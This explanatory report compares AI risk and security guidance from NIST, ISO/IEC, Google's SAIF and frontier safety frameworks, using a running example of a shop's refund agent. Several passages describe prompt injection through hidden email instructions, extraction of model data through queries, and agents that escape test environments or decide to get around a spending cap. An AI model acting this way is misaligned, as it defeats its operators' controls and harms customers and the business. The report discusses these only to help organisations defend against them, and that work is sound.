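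AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on AI, with terms, definitions and known mitigations. The 2025 edition gives each kind of attack an identification number, so that people can refer to it precisely in other documents. A security team could use the taxonomy at the threat step, as it could Google's list of risks. NIST describes the attacks in more technical detail than Google, but doesn't divide responsibility between model creators and consumers.

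A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Apostol Vassilev, Maia Hamin and three colleagues, appeared on 9 November 2026. The team includes people from Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs. NIST (2026) says in its announcement that the new edition focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately. The taxonomy can list only attacks that somebody has thought of. Vassilev set out theoretical limits to how robust AI security and alignment can be in a May 2026 paper listed in NIST's *Search Publications*.

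AI 800-1, on misuse risk, comes closest to a frontier safety framework. It covers "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could also do serious harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon. The first draft, from July 2024, set seven objectives for developers, from anticipating how people might misuse a model to telling the public about the risk, and including managing the risk of theft. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, the draft covers people who use a model to harm others without compromising the developer's system.

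To manage misuse risk, a developer first has to measure it. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), dated 24 November, announces a separate draft, SP 2400-801, on how to do this. Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. If 30% of novices pass a test of planning laboratory work with a model's help, the model adds little if 28% would have passed with an ordinary search engine, but a great deal if only 2% would have. Company frameworks, including Anthropic's threshold for weapons, depend on such comparisons. If developers agreed on how to run them, outsiders could much more easily tell whether a company had applied its threshold fairly.

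### The Cyber AI Profile

Many security teams already use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide whose current version, 2.0, has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies that framework to AI. The AI Risk Management Framework is a separate document with its own profiles, and the two frameworks share only one function name, Govern.

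Megas and colleagues divide the subject into three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to improve its cyber defences, and "Thwart" covers withstanding attackers who use AI. The last area matters even to an organisation that uses no AI, because attackers may use it to fake a convincing video call from an employee's boss.

For each result in the Cybersecurity Framework, the draft profile gives considerations for the focus areas and a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists examples such as giving AI systems their own identities and credentials, stopping agents from running arbitrary code, and deciding in advance when to take away an agent's autonomy during an incident. The last would help the shop, which could switch its agent to drafting refunds for human approval as soon as an alert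 goes off. The profile doesn't give specific instructions for reaching the results, only references to other documents that might help. A security manager can use it to decide what to work on first, but engineers need more exact instructions to carry out the work.

### What a control overlay changes

NIST plans to provide control overlays for securing AI systems. Its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, contains about 1,000 controls and enhancements, and US federal agencies have to choose from it to protect their systems. An overlay adapts part of the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. Overlay developers can select controls, change their wording, explain how they apply, and fill in values that the catalogue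 leaves open, such as how often to run a scan.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline with worked examples for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things. The use cases include a system that predicts when machines need maintenance and one that screens job candidates. The table shows how the outline treats three existing controls.

| Control | In the general catalogue | In the draft overlay |
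|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Give users, and programs acting for them, only the access that their tasks require | Apply this to AI agents and other machine identities, and consider giving each its own |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Scan at a frequency the organisation chooses | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
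| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | Stop information from leaving, and test whether it can | Also test what an attacker can extract by using the model |

An auditor would normally check least privilege by looking at the accounts of employees and ordinary programs. NIST suggests giving the pipeline that trains a model, the service that runs it and the software that monitors it each its own identity. Each identity should have access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. For model weights, this could mean that the training pipeline can write a new weights file, the service that runs the model can read the file but not change it, and the monitoring software can neither read nor change it. An engineer can test this by trying to copy the weights using the monitoring account.

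Under the same control, the shop would give its refund agent its own account instead of the customer service team's login, so that the logs show whether a person or the agent paid a refund. The shop would also remove the agent's access to anything it doesn't need, such as supplier contracts. This limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it, because an agent that obeys a fraudster's email uses permissions it legitimately has.

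The exfiltration control changes the most. In an ordinary system, attackers steal files, and security teams watch for large or unusual transfers out of the network. With an AI model, information about the model or its training data can also leak through its answers, one normal-looking query at a time. NIST therefore suggests testing whether an attacker could feed in data that helps extract more. It adds that exfiltration may do less damage during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That may be true of a model that predicts machine failures, but it would be a poor assumption for a frontier developer, whose unreleased weights may be the most dangerous thing it owns.

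The overlay looks less powerful given how little it changes the controls. NIST worked out eleven controls as examples. It did not change the requirement in any of them, and it filled in a value only for vulnerability scanning, where part of that value still lets the organisation choose the interval. The rest of the new text is discussion. However, six of the eleven controls, including the one on exfiltration, are not in the standard set that NIST recommends for systems of moderate importance, so an organisation that used the overlay would be adding them. NIST listed nearly 50 more controls that it might include.

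That standard set is a questionable starting point. NIST assumes that an organisation already has it in place and that a security failure would have a "moderate" impact, meaning serious but not severe or catastrophic harm. But companies write frontier safety frameworks because they think the theft or misuse of a model could be catastrophic. NIST has said that it will revisit the assumption. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

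### When the agent itself is the problem

Most of these security documents address threats from attackers. NIST took a different approach in October 2026, a few months after models from several companies escaped their test environments. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

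The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine its operator's rules or security measures. An attacker's instructions count as instructions, so if the shop's agent pays a fraudster because of a hidden command, that is an ordinary security incident. It would be a control incident if the agent decided by itself to get around the $100 cap to finish its work sooner. The distinction is useful because the two need different remedies. For example, a better email filter would help only against the hidden command.

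The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Operators should check that their monitoring works and that nobody can tamper with it, which matters when the monitored agent is good at hacking. They should also notify the government, and verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. A frontier developer could adopt these practices as they stand, while the overlay for machine maintenance seems harder to adopt unchanged. But the practices are voluntary, like the rest of NIST's guidance, so a company can choose not to report an escape.

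More guidance on incidents will probably follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026. The report proposes updating NIST's general guide to incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developers, deployers and users. CoSAI tried to settle much the same question earlier in the year.

### Where the documents stand in late 2026

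Much of the guidance is unfinished, especially on security.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | All AI risks | Final since January 2023, under revision |
| Generative AI Profile | Twelve risks of generative AI | Final since July 2024 |
| Critical infrastructure profile | AI in power grids and similar systems | Concept note of April 2026 |
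| SP 800-218A | Secure development of models | Final since July 2024 |
| AI 100-2 | Taxonomy of attacks | Final since March 2025, with comments on the new draft due by 18 December 2026 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Draft |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Draft, with comments due by 22 February 2027 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity and AI | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 control overlays | Security controls for AI systems | Outline of January 2026 |
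| SP 800-239 | Security of AI data centres | Draft of July 2026 |
| Key practices for incidents | Agents in training and testing | Version 1.0 of October 2026 |

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says only that version 1.0 "is being revised", but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST made the same edits to the Generative AI Profile, they would affect the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts, and perhaps the one on bias. They would not affect the advice on security. The instruction shows that the US government can direct NIST to drop a topic, which no single government could do to an ISO standard. A company that based its policy on version 1.0 can keep using that version, but its customers may soon need to ask which version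 it means.

*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a profile that NIST intends to write but has not yet written. The profile would help infrastructure operators tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. Sheh and Stanley emphasise deterministic behaviour, meaning the same input always produces the same result, and systems that fail safely. Language models often do not behave that way, so operators will probably need ordinary software around them, like Google's policy engine for agents. One of NIST's examples follows this pattern, with a robot that has a deterministic fail-safe controller.

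The other projects are running late. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft of the Cyber AI Profile in 2026, but the renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST also planned to release drafts of the first two overlay volumes by the end of June 2026, but when it updated the overlays project page in October, the January outline was still the newest text available. It hopes to finish all five volumes in 2027, "pending available resources".

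The publication order is also unfortunate for anyone worried about frontier models. An overview comes first, followed by volumes on predictive AI and generative AI. The volume for AI developers, where model weights matter most, is fourth, and the one on agents is last. In 2026, Schlenoff noted in *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit* that there were no consensus standards for agents yet either. Until NIST publishes the developer and agent volumes, a developer that wants official controls for its weights or agents has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

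## Coverage: which risks each document addresses

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) covers prompt injection in detail but leaves out bias, while ISO/IEC 23894 covers bias but has nothing specific on prompt injection. The table compares five kinds of document on nine risks. A risk counts as named if it appears, under the table's name or a clear equivalent, in the main text or in a list of risks, objectives, actions or controls. It counts as implied if only a broader term, such as "security", would cover it.

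| Risk | Google's SAIF | Frontier safety frameworks | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's framework and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Theft of weights | Named | Named | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Prompt injection | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Supply chain | Named | Implied | Implied | Named | Named |
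| Dangerous capabilities | Absent | Named | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Agents exceeding their task | Named | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Absent | Named by some | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Bias and rights | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| Incident reporting | Implied | Named by some | Implied | Named | Named |

The NIST column covers the AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile, but not NIST's drafts or separate security documents. The marks for ISO/IEC 42001 are based on its requirements and list of controls, since those are what auditors check. The twelve frontier safety frameworks differ from one another, so their column shows the most common position.

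All four absences are in the company columns. ISO/IEC 23894 has none, but it names only one of the nine risks. Most of the rows are security or frontier problems, which affects this result. A tenth row for environmental impact, which ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's profile both list, would add two more absences to the company columns.

### Cells that need explaining

Documents can name the same risk for different reasons. Google's SAIF compares model theft to code theft and describes it as a threat to intellectual property, security and privacy. Frontier developers worry more about what a thief could do with a model that has no safeguards. A company that followed only SAIF might therefore protect its most profitable model best and leave an experimental model that is good at biology less secure.

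Frontier safety frameworks only partly cover prompt injection. Companies defend against jailbreaks, which Google counts as a kind of prompt injection, because a jailbreak can get weapons advice past the filters. Hidden instructions that make a shop's agent pay false refunds do too little harm to fall under a capability threshold. With the daily limit from the earlier example, each shop could lose at most $15,000 a month, so an attack would have to hit more than 66,000 such shops in a month to pass the $1 billion at which OpenAI counts an incident as systemic.

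The documents differ similarly in the scale of the agent risks they cover. Google's "rogue actions" include ordinary mistakes in planning or reasoning, such as emailing the wrong person. Frontier developers are concerned with models that sabotage research or escape control. NIST's July 2024 profile deals more with how people use AI than with what agents do unasked. NIST addresses unasked actions directly in a separate document, its incident practices of October 2026.

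ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations that "the internal use of AI systems should be considered, if any". That sentence gives no method and doesn't mention unreleased models. But a developer that followed it would consider a risk that Google DeepMind leaves out of its deployment safeguards against misuse. OpenAI does require safeguards during development at its "Critical" level, so the frontier column is mixed.

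Bias is missing from Google's 15 risks because Google handles it through its Responsible AI practices. Curry and Beanish do mention that Google filters biased material out of its training data and that customers can require checks such as fairness evaluations before deployment. But the risk map would not prompt a shop to check whether its refund agent rejects more valid claims from people who write poor English.

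Google's framework covers responding to incidents but not reporting them. Curry and Beanish describe tools for isolating a compromised machine or revoking a user's login, which help the company that was attacked. They don't cover telling a regulator or other developers what happened. In ISO/IEC 23894, "recording and reporting" refers to the results of risk management, so it would cover incidents only if a company chose to apply it to them.

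Most of the other "implied" marks in the ISO columns depend only on the word "security", which both standards list as something an organisation should care about. ISO/IEC 42001 omits the detail by design. According to the introduction in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national edition, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can combine it with other frameworks and their own experience.

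### How NIST matched its framework to ISO/IEC 23894

Companies that use several documents often rely on crosswalks. A crosswalk lists the parts of one document beside the numbers of the passages in another that cover the same subjects, and anything left over goes into a note. NIST matched its own framework to ISO/IEC 23894 as follows.

| NIST function | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|
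| Govern | Leadership (5.2), integration (5.3), design, including roles and resources (5.4), evaluation of the framework (5.6), introduction to the process (6.1) |
| Map | The organisation's context (5.4.1), scope, context and criteria (6.3.2 to 6.3.4), identification of assets, risk sources, events and consequences (most of 6.4.2), risk analysis (6.4.3), recording and reporting (6.7) |
| Measure | Improvement (5.7), risk criteria (6.3.4), identification of controls (6.4.2.5), assessment of consequences and likelihood (6.4.3.2 and 6.4.3.3), risk evaluation (6.4.4), monitoring and review (6.6), recording and reporting (6.7) |
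| Manage | Implementation (5.5), evaluation of the framework (5.6), improvement (5.7), choice and planning of treatments (6.5.2 and 6.5.3), monitoring and review (6.6), recording and reporting (6.7) |

NIST lists clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as the only one with no match. NIST still covers consultation in part, because clause 5.4.5, on setting up communication and consultation, maps to Govern. That clause is about making arrangements to consult people, whereas 6.2 is about consulting them on a particular risk. The refund shop could open a complaints address for customers, which would count under 5.4.5, without ever asking any of them what the agent should be allowed to decide.

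NIST doesn't explain why 6.2 has no match. The reason may be that consultation runs through the whole process and belongs to no single function, but the same is true of recording and reporting, which maps to three functions. The table also omits Clause 4, which contains the eight principles, and NIST doesn't list it as unmatched. So even an official crosswalk's list of gaps depends on what its makers chose to compare.

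### What a match does not show

A match means that two passages deal with the same subject, but someone who has followed one may still have most of the other's work to do. Under clause 6.4.2.5, for instance, the shop would identify the controls it already has, such as its email filter. NIST matches this clause to Measure, under which its profile suggests attacking the system with prompt injections. The shop would still have to run those attacks after listing the filter.

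NIST's crosswalk also matches clauses only to the four functions, not to the 72 subcategories, so the shop can tell that its list of controls belongs under Measure, but not which subcategory it fits. Because recording and reporting appears under three functions, the shop could present the same records as progress on all three.

Some crosswalks are more careful about this. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, labels most of its matches with ISO/IEC 23894 "as a subset". Its requirements concern only security, whereas the ISO guidance covers all AI risk. For example, its requirement to identify security threats covers only part of what ISO means by identifying risk sources. A certified company can see from the label that it hasn't finished the ISO step. The label is accurate, though HITRUST also has a commercial reason to point out what its security certificate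 doesn't cover, since it sells assessments against both ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework.

West, Hubbard and Friedman, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, used NIST's four functions to compare ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework with White House executive orders and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments. They acknowledge that these differ in focus, scope and audience, and treat them as complementary. That seems right, but if the functions are so broad that a diplomatic statement and a certifiable standard can both go under "Govern", a company learns very little from a match there about what to do.

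### Three differences that mapping cannot remove

Dhiman argues that crosswalks tend to obscure differences that go beyond vocabulary. He compares ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the European Union's AI Act, and finds that they differ in their legal status, what they govern and their concept of risk.

The Act is binding, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard that companies can be certified against. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove that a company obeys the Act, however closely the two texts match. The EU plans to introduce harmonised standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until those standards are in place, treating a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance is a "category error", according to Dhiman.

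The documents also apply to different things. The Act covers AI systems and the parties that supply or use them, NIST's framework covers risk management over a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system. A bank might have an excellent company-wide rule on data quality and still train its credit-scoring system on poor data. An auditor could then rightly approve the rule while a regulator rightly faulted the system.

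The Act assigns many systems to a risk category in advance, according to their intended purpose. Under NIST's framework, an organisation measures risk in context, and under ISO/IEC 42001 it assesses and keeps improving how it handles risk. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the bank's system remains high-risk even if the bank measures a low residual risk. Dhiman recommends recording each verdict separately and never averaging them.

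He doesn't discuss company frameworks, but the same differences apply to them. A company can rewrite its own framework, but not a law or a standard. SAIF covers the components of a system, while a frontier safety framework covers a model. A capability threshold is closer to the Act's list than to NIST's measurements, because the company decides in advance which abilities count as dangerous.

Crosswalks can still be useful. Dhiman wants companies to keep one library of controls and evidence, so that the bank's bias test could support its certificate, its NIST work and its legal file. That would save effort, but he notes that nobody has yet tested his scheme in long-term field studies.

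### An attempt to measure the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much protection such documents give. They examined NIST's framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, and the European Commission's ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They did not examine ISO standards or company frameworks.

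Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read the three documents line by line. They looked for "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if someone carried them out as written. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, mostly the serious ones, and a concern survived if at least three of them accepted it. The researchers gave each concern a score:

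Risk score = probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4)

They found 136 concerns and calculated several measures from the scores.

| Measure | NIST's framework | UK toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns found | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Average risk score, out of 20 | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| "Compliance-security gap" | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |
| Attack index | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Average root-cause score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

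The best-known result, 69.23% for NIST's framework, is the share of recorded concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. It is presented as the share of identified risks that the framework leaves "unaddressed", but the formula doesn't support that description because it counts every serious concern as unaddressed. The researchers recorded only flaws, so the figure doesn't measure how many risks NIST handles well.

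The 69.23% figure is also uncertain. In their section on NIST, Madhavan and colleagues count 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns, which makes 49 out of 78, or 63%. In their discussion, they give the gap as 56.41%. Their summary table of concerns swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows. They kept 69.23% in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

The two measures in the bottom rows have a deeper problem. For the root-cause score, the researchers sorted the concerns into causes, such as under-defined processes and ambiguous wording, and calculated each cause's share of the total risk. Shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes:

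Four causes: 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

Three causes: 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33

The bottom row shows only that the researchers found four kinds of cause in NIST's framework and the UK toolkit, and three in ALTAI. They still cite these averages as evidence of weak guidance.

The attack index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the results. It therefore measures how far the concerns cluster under one cause, not how easily someone could attack a system. ALTAI scores worst because 19 of its 28 concerns came from under-defined processes. A document with a single concern would score 1, the worst possible result, while one with 400 concerns spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25.

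Madhavan and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on subjective ratings, made no allowance for concerns they had missed, and assessed each document as if an organisation used nothing else. The last assumption puts NIST's framework at a disadvantage, because it refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity documents. They concede that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were meant to protect rights and promote trustworthy AI, but say they tested them as security guides because organisations use them that way. The real incidents they describe are only illustrations, and one of them, the 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem, happened eight years before NIST's framework existed.

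The researchers' readings of the documents are more useful than the numbers based on them. They point out that NIST's text doesn't define "acceptable limits" or specify how often "regular tracking" should happen or when a component "exceeds risk tolerances". These complaints are fair, and anyone can check them against the text. But whether a passage is too vague depends partly on who reads it. The experts rejected nine of the concerns about NIST because competent staff could deal with them. The researchers also changed their minds about one piece of advice in the UK toolkit, to consult a data protection officer, once they realised that a company could document the consultation.

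A better formula might not solve the problem. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies machine learning security, argues that there is no "security meter" for AI and that benchmarks can't supply one. It notes that software security spent decades on attack tests and code analysis before settling on standards for how organisations work.

### Too narrow or too general

The coverage table supports two complaints. The first is that company frameworks are too narrow, since they leave out harms such as bias that a company may cause without being attacked. Google can reply that SAIF is only part of what it does. Curry and Beanish report that Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and that an assessor has compared Google Cloud's AI with NIST's framework. If these and Google DeepMind's frontier framework are counted, no row of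 the table is marked absent for Google. A smaller company that adopts SAIF because it is free and public gets only the security part.

The other complaint is that standards are too general to protect anything. *CORTEX* (2025) criticises NIST's framework for giving no formal method of quantifying risk, and *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) classes it as guidance with broad coverage. Both papers may stress this gap to support their own scoring systems, but the gap is real. Not all standards are so general, though. A draft European standard on AI security, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, names data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to mislead a model. It is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate.

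Whether generality or narrowness is the worse fault depends on who would suffer the harm. Generality is worse against attackers, who need only one method that the defenders didn't think of. A general term like "security" doesn't help the defenders identify that method. For people outside the company, narrowness is worse, because the company may lose nothing when it harms them. If the shop used only Google's risk map, it would probably install the filter and the cap but never count the 200 valid claims that its agent rejects each month. If it used only ISO/IEC 23894, it would have a good chance of noticing the affected customers but might not think of hidden instructions until after it had paid a few fraudulent claims.

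## Method: how each decides that a risk is acceptable

Once an organisation has listed a risk, it has to decide whether to accept it. The shop with the refund agent set a limit on expected loss of $100 a month. Frontier developers mostly name a capability that a model may not have unless certain safeguards are in place. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the two methods stage by stage. It sets the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI beside ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and standards on product safety and medical devices. Some of the frameworks have changed a lot since, but the companies still base the decision mainly on capabilities.

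| Stage | Under the standards | In the five company frameworks | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | The organisation works from a stated definition | Mostly unstated | Standards |
| Criteria | It decides how to measure likelihood and consequences, and how much is acceptable | A capability, described in words and seldom justified | Standards on reasons, companies on ease of use |
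| Identification | It searches widely for sources, events and people affected | A short list of severe risks, chosen in advance | Standards on breadth, companies on frontier risks |
| Analysis | It combines several techniques to estimate the risk | Tests of the model, with quick tests that can trigger deeper ones | Companies on testing, standards on estimating |
| Evaluation | It compares the estimate with the criteria | Test results compared with a threshold and tied to a release decision | Companies on clear decisions |
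| Treatment | It justifies and plans its measures, then assesses the remaining risk | Specific safeguards, with little on how well they must work | Companies on measures, standards on residual risk |

Ziosi and colleagues don't pick winners, so the last column is a judgement based on their findings.

### From a definition to a list of risks

ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on objectives. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Companies rarely say which definition they use, but OpenAI says it looks at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline. Microsoft seems to do the same.

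Companies use different baselines to judge the risk a new model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. If a company compares each model with its previous one and accepts a 10% increase in risk every time, the risk after ten models is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, though no single decision broke the rule. Researchers call this the "boiling frog" problem. European transport regulation has a stricter rule, under which a new system may not add any risk compared with the best existing ones.

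Companies also narrow the list of risks before they start testing. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta uses nearly the same conditions but doesn't require a risk to be measurable. OpenAI's extra condition is practical, because a company can't apply a threshold to a risk it can't measure. But the condition can exclude a serious risk because nobody has invented a test for it. Under ISO 31000, an organisation would have to consider that gap in its knowledge when identifying risks.

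The standards, too, are weak on how to find risks. ISO publishes guidance on techniques such as tracing a failure back to its causes, but few people have explored how well these work for frontier AI. A developer that followed only ISO 31000 would know to search widely but not where to look. Meta's engineers probably learn more about where to look from the company's workshops with outside experts, which work through how an attacker might use a model.

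### Early warnings and the two meanings of "evaluation"

The companies' most useful addition to risk analysis is the early-warning trigger. Microsoft first checks a model for leading indicators of dangerous ability and assesses it more deeply only if it finds them. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar first stage. This lets a developer focus its experts on the models most likely to need their attention. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, has detailed advice on risk analysis but nothing like these triggers.

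Under ISO 14971, a medical device manufacturer can reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how differences between the devices might affect hazards. Meta uses comparable models to decide which tests to run, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether it examines differences between the models in the same way.

The word "evaluation" causes confusion because AI developers and ISO use it differently. Developers use it for a test of a model, such as a set of exam questions on virology. ISO counts such a test as part of risk analysis, and uses "risk evaluation" for the next step, in which the organisation compares the level of risk with its criteria. A developer can therefore complete all its model evaluations without doing a risk evaluation. If 35% of novices using a model pass a test of planning laboratory work, the developer still has to work out what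 that means for the probability of an attack. Companies seldom explain how they do this, or how they combine the results of several tests.

The company frameworks are clearer about what happens after a risk is assessed. Meta linked its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO 31000 leaves the organisation a wider choice, including more analysis or no action. Guide 51 adds the useful precaution of evaluating the risk both before and after applying safeguards. Microsoft does this, but it is less common among the other companies.

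### Safeguards, outsiders and incidents

Guide 51 also ranks safeguards. Engineers should first try to make the product safe by design, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because a guard can fail and a user can ignore a warning. For an AI model, removing dangerous material from the training data is closest to safe design. A filter on the model's answers serves as a guard, and a usage policy serves as information for users.

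The ranking may not hold for AI, however. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that filtering training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific knowledge, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A developer therefore can't assume that the measure nearest to safe design will be the most effective. Companies offer more AI-specific measures, such as staged release, than ISO/IEC 23894 does, but they rarely publish a plan for implementing them.

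Companies have gone further than the general standards in involving outsiders. ISO 31000 covers consultation, but OpenAI's framework also provides for third parties to test its models and stress-test its safeguards. ISO 31000 and Guide 51 don't explicitly cover incident reporting, whereas Microsoft has a channel for staff to report serious incidents, and Anthropic had separate incident procedures.

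The standards handle resources better than the company frameworks do. ISO 31000 requires top managers to provide enough resources for risk work, while most company frameworks are vague about this or don't mention it. This matters because even a well-designed trigger is of little use if nobody has time to do the deeper assessment.

Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded in February 2026 that frontier safety frameworks "do not fully align with international risk management standards". They added that nobody has an established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

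### A probability or a capability

The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to happen at most once in a billion flight hours. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at all times, they would fly 87.6 million hours a year, and the limit would allow one such failure about every 11 years. Because the agency has stated a number, people can argue about whether that is too many.

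British nuclear regulators use two limits. For each plant, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the usual approach in safety engineering is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Both industries specify a kind of harm and how often it may happen.

A typical company capability threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says this phrase identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. Two biologists could easily disagree about whether some help was "meaningful". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same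 verdict on a model.

Cohere, xAI and Magic are partial exceptions. Cohere sorts risks by likelihood and severity, but it uses words, from low to very high, instead of numbers. xAI and Magic set numerical thresholds for scores on tests of ability. A score of 60% on a virology test is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

Every company that releases a model accepts some risk, whether or not it states a limit. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that the limit is often implicit in what the company does, such as restricting access or delaying a release. Outsiders then have to infer the limit after the company has acted.

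### A weight-theft threshold restated as a risk

A capability threshold for protecting model weights might read:

If a model could significantly help novices make a biological weapon, its developer must protect the weights against criminal groups and insiders.

Restated as a risk criterion, with an invented limit, it could become:

There must be less than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone steals the weights and uses them in a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people and would have failed without the weights.

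To apply this criterion, the developer needs at least three numbers. Suppose there is a 2% chance of theft in a year and a 5% chance that stolen weights reach a group that attempts such an attack. Suppose also that the model raises the group's chance of success from 1% to 4%, or by 3 percentage points. Then:

2% × 5% × 3% = 0.003% a year, or 3 in 100,000

This is three times the limit, so the developer has to improve its security or hold back the model. The problem is the source of the numbers.

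| Input | Invented value | What the developer can find out | What nobody can estimate well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in a year | 2% | Whether a hired team of attackers gets in | How many capable groups will try, and how hard |
| Weights reach a group that attempts an attack | 5% | Very little | What unknown thieves intend and whom they would supply |
| Added chance of success | 3 points | How much the model helps people with parts of the task | Whether help with the parts adds up to a working weapon |

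If each input could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 3 in 100 million to 3 in 100. All three errors are unlikely to be in the same direction. But if just one input is ten times too high, the true risk is 3 in a million, which is well within the developer's limit. A company that wanted to release the model could probably find defensible inputs that allowed it to.

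The restated threshold is still useful, because it shows how capability and security depend on each other. With the same chances of theft and attempted attack, the limit allows the model to add at most 1 percentage point to a group's chance of success:

1/100,000 ÷ (2% × 5%) = 1%

If better security cut the chance of theft to 0.2%, the limit would allow 10 points. If a company names a capability without showing a calculation like this, readers can't tell why it set the threshold there.

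### Which kind of threshold to use

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose roughly that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They advise against applying a risk threshold as a strict rule while risk estimates remain so unreliable.

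The best argument for capability thresholds is that companies can already test for them. A developer can measure how a model performs before release, but it can't observe the probability of an attack that has never happened. But danger also depends on things outside the model. If suppliers of biological materials screened customers more strictly, the risk would fall, though the model's score would stay the same. Capability tests also work poorly for harms to people's rights, which may not show up in a model's performance.

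Risk thresholds have the advantage of stating how much risk a company will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to change the limit after seeing an inconvenient result, and that it helps companies spend their safety budget where it reduces risk most. A company can also replace a safeguard with a better one without rewriting its limit. However, staff may adjust the risk estimate until it falls within the limit, which is easy when every input is uncertain. This seems a good reason to let outsiders see the inputs, but a weaker reason to have no limit, because staff can also skew a judgement about "meaningful uplift".

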